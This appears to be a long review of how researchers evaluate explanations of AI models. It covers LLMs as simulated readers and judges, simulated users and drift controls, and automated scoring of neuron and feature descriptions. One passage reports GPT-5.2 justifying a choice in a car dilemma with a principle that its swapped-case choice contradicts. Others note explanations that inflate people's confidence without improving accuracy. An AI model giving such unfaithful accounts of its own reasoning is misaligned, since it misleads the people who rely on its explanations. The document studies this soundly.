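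The two best models, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o mini, reproduced six of the original study's nine statistical results. Agreement with people was highest on the predictions and lowest on confidence. Model size did not reliably predict agreement, since the small version of Llama 3 agreed with people more often than the large one.

Agreement was also generally better when the researchers gave a model its earlier answers and when they averaged several runs. They could tell which set-up worked best only because they had people's results to compare with, which a researcher who uses language models to avoid a human study would not have. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues also warn that the models' training data may have included material about the original study, and that one study of two similar kinds of explanation is limited evidence for general conclusions.

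*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) cites this result as support for a much larger experiment, which compares methods that explain a text classifier through *concepts*. These are patterns in the classifier's internal activity, usually represented by a few words. For example, a concept represented by "teeth" and "dentistry" might push the classifier towards labelling a biography "dentist". The language model first reads a description of the task, sometimes with the classifier's main concepts. It then studies examples of the classifier's outputs, with or without explanations. Finally, it predicts the classifier's outputs for new texts. It gets no explanations at this stage because they could reveal the answer.

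The main experiment covered 24,560 combinations of dataset, classifier, method and other settings, and cost about $7. Non-negative matrix factorisation ranked first with GPT-4o mini and with two versions of Gemini. With GPT-4o mini, two of the five methods ranked below giving no explanation. No one could run a human study on this scale, but Poché and colleagues acknowledge they have no proof that people would rank the methods in the same order. The three language models may agree on the best method because they process text in similar ways.

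### Readers that already know the answer

When the classes in *ConSim* had their real names, explanations made no detectable difference to GPT-4o mini's predictions. It seemed to be classifying the texts itself, without using the concepts. To prevent this, Poché and colleagues replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0", and explanations then clearly helped.

A follow-up with the same first author found problems with both versions. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, chose test cases so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. A reader who always gave the correct class would therefore score 0.5. But on several datasets, language models scored more than 0.7 when they had seen only the task description and the class names. If e is the share of the classifier's mistakes that such a reader reproduces, then even if it matches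 every correct output,

0.5 + 0.5e = 0.7

so e is at least 0.4. The language model was making at least 40% of the same mistakes as the classifier without having seen a single one of its outputs. Presumably the same ambiguous texts misled both.

Because the language model and the classifier already agreed so often, explanations added little. For one group of medical biographies, a good method represented "dentist" by words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while a poor one used "scholarship" and "professor", yet both had the same average score, 0.712. Explicitly telling the language model to simulate the classifier generally made its predictions worse. Explanations helped most on texts with easily confused labels, such as anger and annoyance, where the language model did less well without them.

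Hiding the class names creates a different shortcut. Poché and colleagues tested a dummy explanation whose only concepts were the class names. A reader who learns from it that Class_0 goes with "surgeon" can classify the biographies from general knowledge. The dummy contains nothing about how the classifier works, yet it scored higher than every real method. The researchers recommend including such a dummy in every test with hidden names, and choosing tasks that a language model can't already do. Their simulators were fairly small models, with up to 15 billion parameters and no extended reasoning, so larger ones might use explanations differently.

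People can also rely on their knowledge of the world instead of the explanation, and *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful? (2024)* points out that this is hard to prevent. But people and language models know different things, so this won't inflate their scores equally.

### The same questions for people and language models

Some researchers use a program's improvement to estimate how useful an explanation is to people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations (2026)*, for example, trains one agent with explanations and another without, and uses the difference in their accuracy as the estimate. The paper justifies this with earlier work that found a positive correlation between simulatability and human evaluations.

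Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a related question, and asked them to predict GPT-4's answer to the related question. The volunteers were right 61.4% of the time without GPT-4's explanation of its first answer and 63.4% of the time with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Their average confidence was 3.2 out of 5 without the explanation and 4.4 with it.

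Language models seemed to gain far more. Averaged over all the conditions, explanations raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 by about 31 percentage points and that of GPT-4.1 by about 15. But the language models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while the volunteers always had to choose. These are GPT-4.1's results in one condition, where GPT-4 had written both the follow-up questions and a step-by-step explanation:

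| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it attempted | 76.8% | 91.9% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 66.0% | 80.9% |
| Correct, out of those it attempted | 86.0% | 88.1% |

Most of the program's 15-point gain came from attempting more questions. It usually got the extra ones right, but it never had to guess when it lacked the explanation, so we don't know how many it would have got right without one. On follow-up questions of this kind, the volunteers' score rose from 46% to 47%.

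The language models matched individual volunteers' predictions only about 60% of the time, while random guessing would match them half the time. The most worrying result was that the explanations made people much more confident but hardly more accurate, and a test that records only a program's answers will miss that kind of harm.

### Information about the task or about the model

An explanation can also help a reader by containing useful facts about the subject. If GPT-4 explains that Brazilians speak Portuguese, a reader can answer the next question about Brazil better. That helps the reader predict GPT-4's answer without learning anything about GPT-4.

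One way to detect this is to swap explanations between models. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth had GPT-5 mini predict how three smaller models would answer questions about Wikipedia passages. Llama's step-by-step reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 percentage points. The same reasoning improved predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average, about three-quarters as much.

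Their results for attribution depended on the size of the pieces of text being scored. Naming the highest-scoring sentence improved GPT-5 mini's predictions by 10 to 17 points, depending on the model it was predicting, while naming the top word changed them by about a point or less in either direction. Having another language model rewrite the attribution in more fluent prose gave gains of only about 2 points. Hong and Roth then replaced the reader with a small model that learned from the explanations during training. The two tests agreed fairly well about step-by-step reasoning, but their agreement about attributions was weak or negative. A bank using these tests to choose an attribution could therefore make a different choice depending on which test it used.

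Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used a stricter version of the swap. They asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Five other language models then predicted each model's judgement of a similar case. Because there is less room to improve when predictions are already good, they divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

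(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, the result is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Explanations from a different model that had made the same judgement helped less, even when that model was stronger, so the explanations contained some information about the particular model, not just about heart disease.

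Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one case, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that it would not take active measures. When the men and women changed places, the model chose to swerve. A person who believed the explanation would probably have made the same wrong prediction as the five language models.

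### Explanations that only a program can use

None of these controls can detect an explanation that is informative about the model but useless to a person. Suppose each of the bank's letters ended with a reference number made from the two slopes of its model, so that the refused applicant's letter ended in "0402". An agent trained on a thousand letters would learn to answer what-if questions from the number, and would do just as well if the rest of the letter were gibberish. The applicant would assume the number was for the bank's filing system and learn nothing about the model from it.

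A milder case is the agent that detected the altered ages every time, while people detected them about two-thirds of the time. A weaker program wouldn't necessarily be a better substitute, because it might make different mistakes from the ones people make. GPT-3.5 gained twice as much from explanations as GPT-4.1 did, but both gained far more than the volunteers did.

An agent's failure is more informative than its success, though not conclusive. If a well-trained agent can't answer what-if questions from the scores (5, 3), the bank has good reason to doubt that applicants can. But applicants have experience of work and pay that the agent lacks, so a sentence that doesn't help the agent might remind an applicant of a payslip she forgot to send. The bank could use an agent to discard letters that lack the necessary information, then test whether a few dozen applicants can answer the same questions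 from the remaining letters.

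## Do language-model judges agree with people about explanation quality?

To test a letter on an agent, someone has to choose the what-if questions and work out the answers, and the test won't show whether applicants would find the letter too long or too technical. It is quicker to paste the letter into a language model and ask how good it is. A large language model prompted to rate an explanation is a *language-model judge*.

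A language-model judge will rate almost any quality it is asked about, such as clarity, usefulness or faithfulness. A rating of 5 out of 7 for clarity can't be marked right or wrong the way an agent's answer to a what-if question can, so researchers usually check such ratings by comparing them with people's.

### Four imaginary readers

In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate explanations from five methods, including SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals. The explained models predicted house prices, breast cancer diagnoses, whether customers would leave a phone company, and outcomes in many artificial datasets. The judge rated each explanation on eight qualities, from 1 to 7, and gave a one-sentence reason for every rating. It did this in four roles: a machine-learning developer, a data scientist, a manager and an end user "with no technical background". The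 study produced 138,016 ratings.

Among explanations without charts, clarity got the highest average rating (5.7) and actionability the lowest (2.9). SHAP did best on faithfulness, and counterfactuals did best on clarity and actionability. Ratings were generally lowest in the end-user role. They averaged 1.8 points lower than in the developer role on how easy an explanation was to understand.

These patterns are plausible, but GPT-5.4 might have produced many of them without analyzing the explanations closely. Each prompt named the explanation method and the type of model, and GPT-5.4's training data probably included many papers about both.

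Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues print one of their prompts in full. A model predicts that a customer will stay with the phone company, and a counterfactual lists changes that would reverse the prediction: online backup, paperless billing, and total charges of 8,285 instead of 221. But the customer has no internet service, which the counterfactual leaves unchanged, so he couldn't have online backup. A manager who wanted to keep this customer would learn little from the counterfactual, yet the judge rated this method highest for actionability.

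### What a correlation of 0.69 can hide

To compare the judge with people, Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues recruited 48 adults online. They all rated explanations of a single case from the phone-company data. Four of these explanations were text only: SHAP scores and counterfactuals for each of two models. Four explanations rated on eight qualities gave 32 average ratings from people to set beside 32 from the judge. The rank correlation between the two lists was 0.69. (A rank correlation is 1 if two lists have the same order, 0 if their orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.)

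That sounds like good agreement, but the figure mixes differences between explanations with differences between qualities. Imagine that people and a judge rate two letters on two qualities:

| | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity of letter A | 6 | 5 |
| Clarity of letter B | 5 | 6 |
| Actionability of letter A | 3 | 2 |
| Actionability of letter B | 2 | 3 |

People rate letter A higher for both clarity and actionability, while the judge rates letter B higher for both. The rank correlation is still 0.6, because people and the judge all give higher ratings for clarity than for actionability. With four letters and eight qualities, a judge could reverse people's order of the letters on every quality and still reach 0.97, as long as the qualities came in the same order and ratings for different qualities didn't overlap. The overall correlation therefore can't show a bank choosing between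 letters whether the judge puts them in the right order.

The correlations for single qualities are more relevant, but each rests on only four explanations. They were 1.00 for simplicity, 0.39 for clarity and −0.89 for actionability. Four items have 24 possible orders, so a judge that ranked them at random would match people perfectly one time in 24 and reverse their order just as often. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues call these figures exploratory. Four explanations are too few to prove that GPT-5.4 tends to rank actionability in the opposite order from people, but the figures give no evidence that it judges actionability well, and this is probably the quality that matters most to a refused applicant.

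Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues averaged the judge's ratings over all four roles before comparing them with people's ratings, so the comparison also doesn't show whether the judge in a given role, such as manager, rates explanations as people in that role do.

A different language model might also give different ratings. When Claude Opus 4.7 rated the same explanations for simplicity, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.80 with GPT-5.4's. Ratings from Mistral Small 4, an open model, had correlations of 0.09 with GPT-5.4's and −0.04 with Claude's.

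### Rating faithfulness without the model

One of the eight questions was how closely the explanation reflected the model's real reasoning. GPT-5.4 couldn't check this because it received the type of model, the prediction, some of the feature values and the explanation, but couldn't run the model or see inside it.

Suppose a bug in the bank's software swaps the refused applicant's two Shapley values, so her letter gives income 3 and years in the job 5. The scores still add up to 8, and the letter reads just as well. Now suppose another model produces the same output for her, and its true scores are 3 and 5. Its letter would be identical to the first, so a judge would have to give both the same rating for faithfulness, although only one is correct.

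A judge in this position can catch some errors. For example, if the prompt lists every input to the model, the judge can notice that a letter mentions credit cards when the model doesn't use them. Otherwise, it can only rate how plausible the explanation is. Jacovi and Goldberg made the same argument about human judges, and it applies equally to language models.

The results fit this argument. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues compared the faithfulness ratings for SHAP and LIME with the results of a deletion test, which measures how much the output changes as the top-scored features are removed. The correlation was −0.13. A deletion test has its own biases, so this doesn't prove the ratings were wrong, but the ratings and the test clearly didn't measure the same thing.

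The ratings had a much higher correlation, about 0.75, with a measure of whether an explanation stays the same when the input changes slightly. But the judge saw one explanation at a time, so it couldn't have observed this stability. SHAP was generally more stable than LIME and also got higher faithfulness ratings, which Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues suggest may account for part of the correlation. A stable explanation isn't necessarily faithful, since a method that gave the same explanation for every input would be perfectly stable.

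Adding a chart to an explanation raised the average rating for all eight qualities. These included faithfulness, which a chart can't improve, although it may make the scores easier to read.

The judge's ranking of the four explanations by faithfulness agreed fairly well with people's (0.80). Neither the judge nor the 48 people had access to the model, so this shows only that they found similar explanations convincing.

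### A true reason that doesn't help

Written rules are easier to check than a neural network. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) studied explanations of decisions made by such rules, including the US federal rules for public housing. These rules bar a family from admission if it has net assets above $100,000 or owns a home that is suitable to live in. One imaginary family is over the asset limit and also owns such a home. Gemma-4-12B, an open language model, explained that the family's assets were above the limit and cited the correct regulation.

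The explanation is true, and the rule it describes did lead to the refusal. But if the family brings its assets below the limit and reapplies, the answer will still be no, because it owns a home.

Arunkumar V calls the missing property *recourse validity*. An explanation has it if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision, without changing what the person asked for. (A student who wants one kind of grant doesn't get recourse by applying for another.) To check this, list every smallest set of facts that is enough by itself to cause the refusal. The explanation must cite at least one changeable fact from each set. In symbols, if the sets are R₁, R₂, …, Rₖ and C is the set of cited facts that the person may change, the condition is

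C ∩ Rⱼ ≠ ∅ for every j

Mathematicians call such a C a *hitting set* because it has at least one member in every set on the list. The family's refusal has two sets, {assets} and {home}, and citing the assets covers only the first.

One fact is enough if it belongs to every set. Suppose a bank refuses anyone who has a low income and a new job, and also anyone who has a low income and large debts. For an applicant with all three problems, the sets are {income, job} and {income, debts}. A letter that mentions only her income is valid, because neither rule would apply to her if her income were high enough.

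This test is generous because an explanation can pass without saying which change would work, and one that cites every changeable fact always passes when recourse exists. In one experiment, Arunkumar V had three open models tell people exactly what they would need to change. Between 25% and 34% of the explanations passed, depending on the model, but following the advice as written would have worked only 17% to 21% of the time.

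The full study covered 20 language models and seven sets of rules, for software permissions, food assistance and student aid as well as housing. In six of the seven sets, when a refusal had several reasons, giving only one true reason almost never gave recourse. For refusals with more than one reason, the share of valid explanations ranged from 23% for Gemma-3-12B to 99% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The five Claude and GPT models averaged only 84% on refusals with four or more separate reasons. Asking for every rule that caused the refusal helped all the open models that had much room to improve. Asking what the person should change made almost no difference in the three models tested.

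### The question decides what the judge measures

Arunkumar V then asked three language models to judge 2,800 of these explanations. Each judge received the facts of the case, the rules and the explanation, and gave three ratings from 1 to 5: whether the reasons were true, whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts that the explanation named, and how good the explanation was overall.

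The results use *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen valid explanation higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. For instance, if two valid letters get ratings of 5 and 4 and two invalid ones get 4 and 2, the valid letter has the higher rating in three of the four possible pairs and ties in the other, so the AUROC is 3.5/4, or about 0.88.

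| Judge | Rated 4 or 5 for true reasons | AUROC: are the reasons true? | AUROC: would acting on it work? | AUROC: overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

The first question did little to separate explanations that could help from those that couldn't. This was partly because most of the explanations gave a true reason, so even a perfect judge would have passed them. But the judges were also lenient, and their truth ratings had little relation to whether an explanation gave one of the reasons recorded when the rules were applied.

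For GPT-6 Luna and Gemma, asking about the outcome solved most of the problem. So the bank would learn much more by asking a good judge "Would she get the loan if she did this?" than by asking whether the letter is accurate.

The ratings for overall quality look almost as good, but they depend partly on the question asked before them. When GPT-6 Luna answered the questions separately for 700 of the explanations, its AUROC for quality fell from 0.94 to 0.89, while its AUROC for the outcome hardly changed. Apparently, the model gave more weight to whether the advice would succeed when it had to judge that first. The answers to a vague question can therefore measure different things depending on what else is in the prompt.

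Even with a good question, a judge needs enough information to answer it. GPT-6 Luna had the rules and could work out what would happen to the family, whereas the judge in "XAI-Arena" had no model to consult. Ability also matters, since Qwen had the same rules and question but reached only 0.67. Qwen's ratings alone would not have shown this, but Arunkumar V had a program that computed the right answers.

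When such a program exists, the judge may be unnecessary. Arunkumar V used a language model to identify the facts each explanation cited, and the program applied the rules. On 200 explanations, this gave the same verdict as a human reading of the cited facts 95% of the time. The bank could likewise use a language model to read the letter, which is hard for an ordinary program, and use its own model to check whether the cited changes get the applicant to a score of 10.

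### Judges that pass nearly everything

A judge can also seem to agree with people because both approve of almost everything. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026) compared language-model judges with people on explanations of software failures. Twelve people with a background in software engineering read 24 explanations of eight bugs, along with a short description of each bug's real cause. They passed or failed each explanation on four criteria, and three language models did the same.

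If people pass a share p of the explanations and the judge passes a share q, they will agree on some of them by chance, even if their verdicts are unrelated. The expected share is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

The last column of this table gives that share. The judges' figures are averages over the three models.

| Criterion | People passed | Judges passed | Agreed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
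| Identifies the problem | 91% | 92% | 86% | 85% |
| Gives a clear causal chain | 78% | 93% | 74% | 74% |
| Tells the developer what to do | 90% | 96% | 88% | 87% |
| Is brief enough | 58% | 90% | 58% | 57% |

Porbeck and colleagues conclude that the judges are a reliable substitute for people on the first three criteria but too lenient on brevity. This is hard to accept, because the last column shows that on all four criteria the judges agreed with people about as often as unrelated verdicts would have. A program that passed every explanation would have agreed with people 91% of the time on the first criterion, more often than the judges did, and would have matched or beaten the judges' average on the other three.

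This doesn't show that the judges are useless. All 24 explanations came from the same model, which had all the available debugging information, and most of them were good, so the judges had little chance to show that they could recognise bad ones. People also disagreed with each other. Only 10 of the 24 explanations got the same verdict from all 12 people on whether the explanation identified the problem, and none got the same verdict from all 12 on brevity.

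Porbeck and colleagues also found that repairs succeeded more often with highly rated explanations. They scored each explanation by adding the judge's four verdicts to two computed checks, one for readability and one for references to the code. In the largest set of tests with DeepSeek-V3.2, the model fixed the bug 89% of the time with an explanation from the top-scoring quarter and 34% with one from the bottom quarter. It succeeded 50% of the time with no explanation, so the low-scoring explanations may have done harm.

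This is more encouraging than the agreement figures because it compares the scores with repair results. But some bugs may be easier both to explain and to fix. The same language model also wrote the explanations, judged them and repaired the code, so the scores might predict what helps that model but not what helps a programmer.

### How practitioners use judges

For *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners about how they evaluate machine-written explanations and similar text. All nine said automated judges and metrics were becoming popular. The five at large technology companies said these were almost always the default, because they needed quick results and could rarely wait for people to label data. The academics were more willing to collect human labels. One professor described having people rate a small part of the data and comparing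 their ratings with the automated ones before relying on automated ratings for the rest.

No participant seemed entirely happy with the automated scores. One wanted the system to explain how it had obtained each score. Another said, "if the score is aligned with my judgment, then I trust it." Comparing scores with one's own judgment is a sensible check on clarity, but for faithfulness or usefulness, the person and the automated judge may be wrong in the same way. A third said that his team usually looked at a sample of the outputs and found this "not very satisfactory".

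Hossain and colleagues built a tool for investigating suspicious scores. It shows the evidence behind each score and lets users look for cases where scores disagree. In one case, a model called the relationship between a cow and a sheep symbiotic, when the right answer was that they were competing. One metric gave the model's explanation a perfect score for mentioning both animals, but another gave it 0.33, partly because nobody can verify their relationship from a single photograph.

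Sixteen people with machine learning experience then spent ten minutes with the tool and ten minutes with a simpler, spreadsheet-like version. They found an average of 2.4 possible problems when using the tool and 1.7 when using the simpler version. The researchers didn't verify that these were real errors. Still, the cow and sheep case shows why a bank should read some of the letters its judge rates highly as well as those it rates poorly.

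### Simulating the recipient

Researchers can ask a language model to play the recipient of an explanation instead of rating it. Kalo, Polat and colleagues (2025), in *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance*, tried this with a chatbot that explained how an AI system had learned to define categories such as "Oscar-winning actor". Language models played six kinds of user, including a "data skeptic" and a "curious citizen", and questioned the chatbot for three turns. Another language model then scored the conversations. Those with the curious citizen averaged 5 out of 5 for correctness.

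No person took part in the evaluation, so these scores can't show whether real citizens would understand the chatbot. Kalo and colleagues present the system as a prototype and suggest checking later whether its scores match success in real use.

A much larger experiment compared simulated users with the people they were supposed to represent. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 530 people from 52 countries to talk to four chatbots and rank them. Each person also had a simulated twin, which was GPT-4o given a profile with the person's demographic details, a description of their values and a statement of how they wanted AI to behave.

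The twins did well as a group. Their estimates of each chatbot's popularity correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with those from real people, although this is less impressive than it sounds because there were only four chatbots. When the twins ranked the real people's conversations, they reversed the order of the top two chatbots, which were close together.

Individual twins were poor substitutes. A twin that read the person's own four conversations picked the same favourite as that person 40% of the time, and a twin that held its own conversations did so 32% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. People aren't perfectly consistent either. Kirk and colleagues found that each person's ranking agreed with the scores they had given the four chatbots on the favourite 69% of the time.

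The simulated users chose different topics from the real ones and resembled each other much more than real people do. They were also more strongly influenced by where a chatbot appeared on the screen. They shared some human biases, such as a preference for longer answers and for flattery. So when a simulated user and a person agree, they may both be responding to a shared bias rather than to the quality of the explanation.

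The difference between groups and individuals probably matters for explanations too, although choosing a chatbot isn't the same as understanding a refusal. If the bank wants one letter for everybody, it needs only a simulation that gets the average right, but tailoring each letter requires one that gets individuals right, and a short profile may not be enough for that.

Results can also depend heavily on the choice of language model. Arunkumar V had six open models act as readers, gave them 120 refusals with every reason listed, and asked which facts they would change. Depending on the model, between 11% and 96% of the answers included everything needed to reverse the decision. A researcher using only one of these models could have concluded that the full list was nearly useless or nearly perfect.

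### When the simulated person changes with the letter

In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue that a simulated applicant may not stay the same when the bank shows her two letters. If she did, simulation would have a great advantage over an experiment with a real applicant, who would remember the first letter when she read the second.

A prompt such as "You are a 30-year-old man" specifies almost nothing about the man, and the language model fills in the rest from the context. In an example from Lin and colleagues, one health coach discusses exercise in technical terms and another speaks more generally. The model may respond to the first as a serious athlete would and to the second as a less active person would. If the second coach gets better ratings, that coach may be better, or the model may have simulated a man who is easier to please.

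The same thing could happen with the bank's letters. Given a letter full of financial terms, a language model might simulate an applicant who is better educated than the real ones and understands the terms. The letter would then seem clearer than it is.

To detect this *user drift*, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated person about something that the experiment couldn't have changed, such as race or political party. They call the answer a *negative control*. If its distribution differs between the two versions of the experiment, the two simulated groups aren't the same. They measure the difference by

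TVD = ½ · Σ | P(z | A) − P(z | B) |

where TVD stands for total variation distance, z runs over the possible answers, and A and B are the two versions. Suppose 60% of the simulated applicants who get the technical letter say they have a degree, compared with 35% of those who get the plain one. The distance is ½ × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25. In a randomised experiment on real applicants it would be close to zero, since no letter can give anyone a degree. (A small sample will produce some difference by chance.)

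Lin and colleagues tested six language models on political surveys and on conversations about books and films, and found substantial drift before any correction. In the film conversations, the two smallest and oldest models drifted very little. The researchers expected this, because drift comes from a model's ability to infer what kind of person would be in a given conversation. More capable models may therefore drift more.

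The remedy is to describe the person in more detail. Lin and colleagues asked the simulated users further questions, added some of the answers to their profiles and repeated the experiment. This often reduced the drift, but not for every model. The details also had to be relevant. In the surveys, adding region, income, education and marital status at first increased the drift for several models, while adding answers closely related to the survey topic reduced it. For the letters, a useful detail might be whether the applicant has ever compared two loans.

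Even without drift, the simulation could be wrong about how real applicants behave. A negative control tests whether two simulated groups are comparable, but only a study of real people can show whether those groups behave like real applicants.

### Validating a judge for refused applicants

If the bank wants a judge to choose between versions of its letter, it should first have both the judge and a sample of refused applicants assess the same letters, and check whether they rank them in the same order.

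Testing whether a judge agrees with people takes a lot of letters. With four, an observed correlation of 0.7 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.8 to 0.99. With 40, the interval would be about 0.5 to 0.8. Some of the letters should be bad in known ways, such as giving a false reason, giving only one of two reasons, or being full of jargon. Otherwise, a judge that approves of everything might look excellent. Whoever writes the judge's prompt shouldn't see these letters first, because it is easy to adjust a prompt to give the right answers on a particular set.

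What the bank asks applicants to do with the letters should depend on what the judge is supposed to predict. If that is clarity, the bank can ask applicants whether anything confused them. If it is understanding, applicants should answer what-if questions. If it is usefulness, they should say what they would do next, so that the bank can check whether it would work. The bank should report each of these separately, since a judge could be good at predicting one and bad at another. Faithfulness doesn't belong in this study because applicants can't see the model, but the bank can test it by running the model.

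It also needs two comparisons for the judge. The first is a simple rule, such as preferring the shorter letter, which might do just as well as the judge. The second is another group of applicants, which shows how much agreement is possible, since the judge is unlikely to predict the first group's answers better than other applicants do.

The result applies only to people like those in the study. A judge that predicts well for applicants on average might fail for those still learning English, so the bank should check any group whose needs are likely to differ. It should also repeat at least part of the study when it changes the language model, the prompt or the kind of decision it explains.

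A study with 20 applicants for each of 40 letters would need 800 people. This could be worthwhile for a lender that writes thousands of different letters and can't test them all. A bank choosing among only three letters would do better to skip the judge and test them on applicants.

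## Can machines score machine-written descriptions of a model's parts?

Researchers who study the insides of language models often need a machine to judge explanations, because they have more than anyone could read. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023), GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL and then scored its own descriptions.

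A neuron is a small unit inside a network that produces a number, its *activation*, for each token in a text. A description of a neuron, such as "words about borrowing money", should let a reader predict when its activation will be high. Unlike attribution, which scores a neuron's part in a single answer, a description covers what the neuron responds to in general.

### Predicting activations from a description

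The researchers, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), devised a procedure that most later work has followed. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) set out its steps in *Automated Interpretability*, their notes for a university class. GPT-2 XL first processes 50,000 texts. GPT-4 reads the 20 on which the neuron was most active, along with the activations, and writes a short description. A second copy of GPT-4, the *simulator*, receives this description and some more texts, without the activations, and predicts the neuron's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the real activations, a, and the predictions, s:

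r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √( Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(s − s̄)² )

where ā and s̄ are the averages and each sum runs over all the tokens. Here is an invented neuron on a text of five tokens, with predictions from two possible descriptions:

| | She | repaid | the | loan | early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Predicted from "words about borrowing money" | 0 | 6 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
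| Predicted from "verbs about money" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The real activations average 2 and the first predictions average 3. The products of the differences from those averages add up to 54, and the squared differences add up to 48 and 72, so the first description scores 54/√(48 × 72), or 0.92. For the second description the products add up to zero, so it scores zero, even though the neuron responds a little to "repaid". The score depends only on the pattern of the predictions, so predictions half as large would also score 0.92.

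Most of GPT-4's descriptions scored badly. OpenAI reported over 1,000 neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8, about one in 300, and people wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did. Bills and colleagues also worried that a description might help the simulator in some way that meant nothing to a human reader, but when they checked, people did prefer the descriptions with high scores.

A correlation leaves open what the neuron does. OpenAI's example is a neuron that activates on full stops. Its activation might make the next word start with a capital letter, or it might add one to a running count of sentences. A stricter score deals with this by replacing the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones while GPT-2 XL runs, and measuring how far the probabilities of the next tokens move. If that distance is D, and D₀ is the distance when the neuron's average activation replaces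 the real ones, the score is

1 − D/D₀

so predictions that move the output by 0.02, where the average moves it by 0.10, score 0.8. This is expensive to compute. Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable stand-in.

### Cheaper questions

Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to describe in a sentence. Researchers therefore turned to *sparse autoencoders*. These are second networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few items from a very long list. Each item is called a *learned feature* (different from an input feature such as income), and researchers hope it stands for a single idea.

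*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) replaced the simulator's token-by-token predictions with yes-or-no questions. In *detection*, a language model reads the description and a text, and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in the text. In *fuzzing*, some tokens are marked, and the model decides whether the feature activates on them. For a feature that activates on "loan", the right answer is yes if "loan" is marked and no if "early" is marked instead.

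Fuzzing and detection reveal different faults in a description. Suppose a feature activates on "the" only in contracts, but its description is just "the word 'the'". A scorer will do well at fuzzing, because it can see when the marks are on other words, but badly at detection, because nearly every text contains "the".

Scoring 100,000 features with an open Llama model costs about $590 by detection and about $680 by fuzzing, compared with $3,600 for the cheapest kind of simulation. Paulo and colleagues also had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted the texts. Fuzzing scores agreed best with people's ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59.

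But a yes-or-no question can't test whether a description gets the strength of a response right. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) made 80 artificial features and gave each a correct description and a false one that swapped its strong and moderate activations. Fuzzing-style scoring methods rated the correct description higher for at most 22 of the 80 features. Their own test, in which a judge ranks three texts by how strongly they activate the feature, rated it higher for all 80.

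### High scores without the description

Neuronpedia, a public website, stores descriptions of learned features and the results of fuzzing tests. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen (2026) took 1,001 of these tests, covering 500 random features of the small version of GPT-2, and asked how well a rule could do on them while ignoring the description.

The website's software had cut each active text to 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation, which therefore fell on the ninth token 91% of the time. The inactive texts had marks elsewhere, and more of them, 3.6 on average instead of 1.9. Chen measured balanced accuracy across the active and inactive texts:

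| Scorer | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Says yes if the ninth token has a mark | 0.979 |
| Looks only at the number of marks | 0.969 |
| Language models that read the description | 0.838 |

The ninth-token rule's score is less certain than the score of the rule that counts marks, because it depends on where the marks fell. Neuronpedia hadn't saved their positions, so Chen rebuilt them from what was probably the right version of the code. If the marks on inactive texts had instead fallen at random, the ninth-token rule would score 0.880.

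A score of 0.84 on these texts is weak evidence for a description, since the rules score higher without using it. But Chen's results don't show that the language models relied on such rules. In the few cases where the ninth-token rule gave the wrong answer, 16 for each model tested, the models usually gave the right one. It is unclear whether they used the number of marks.

A network trained on such texts can learn the shortcut. Chen trained a small one on 360 features to predict activations from the texts and descriptions, and its predictions for 100 new features had an average correlation of 0.526 with the real activations. The same network trained without descriptions reached 0.438, or 83% of that score. When Chen tested the first network on ordinary text cut at random points, so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere, its score dropped to 0.193.

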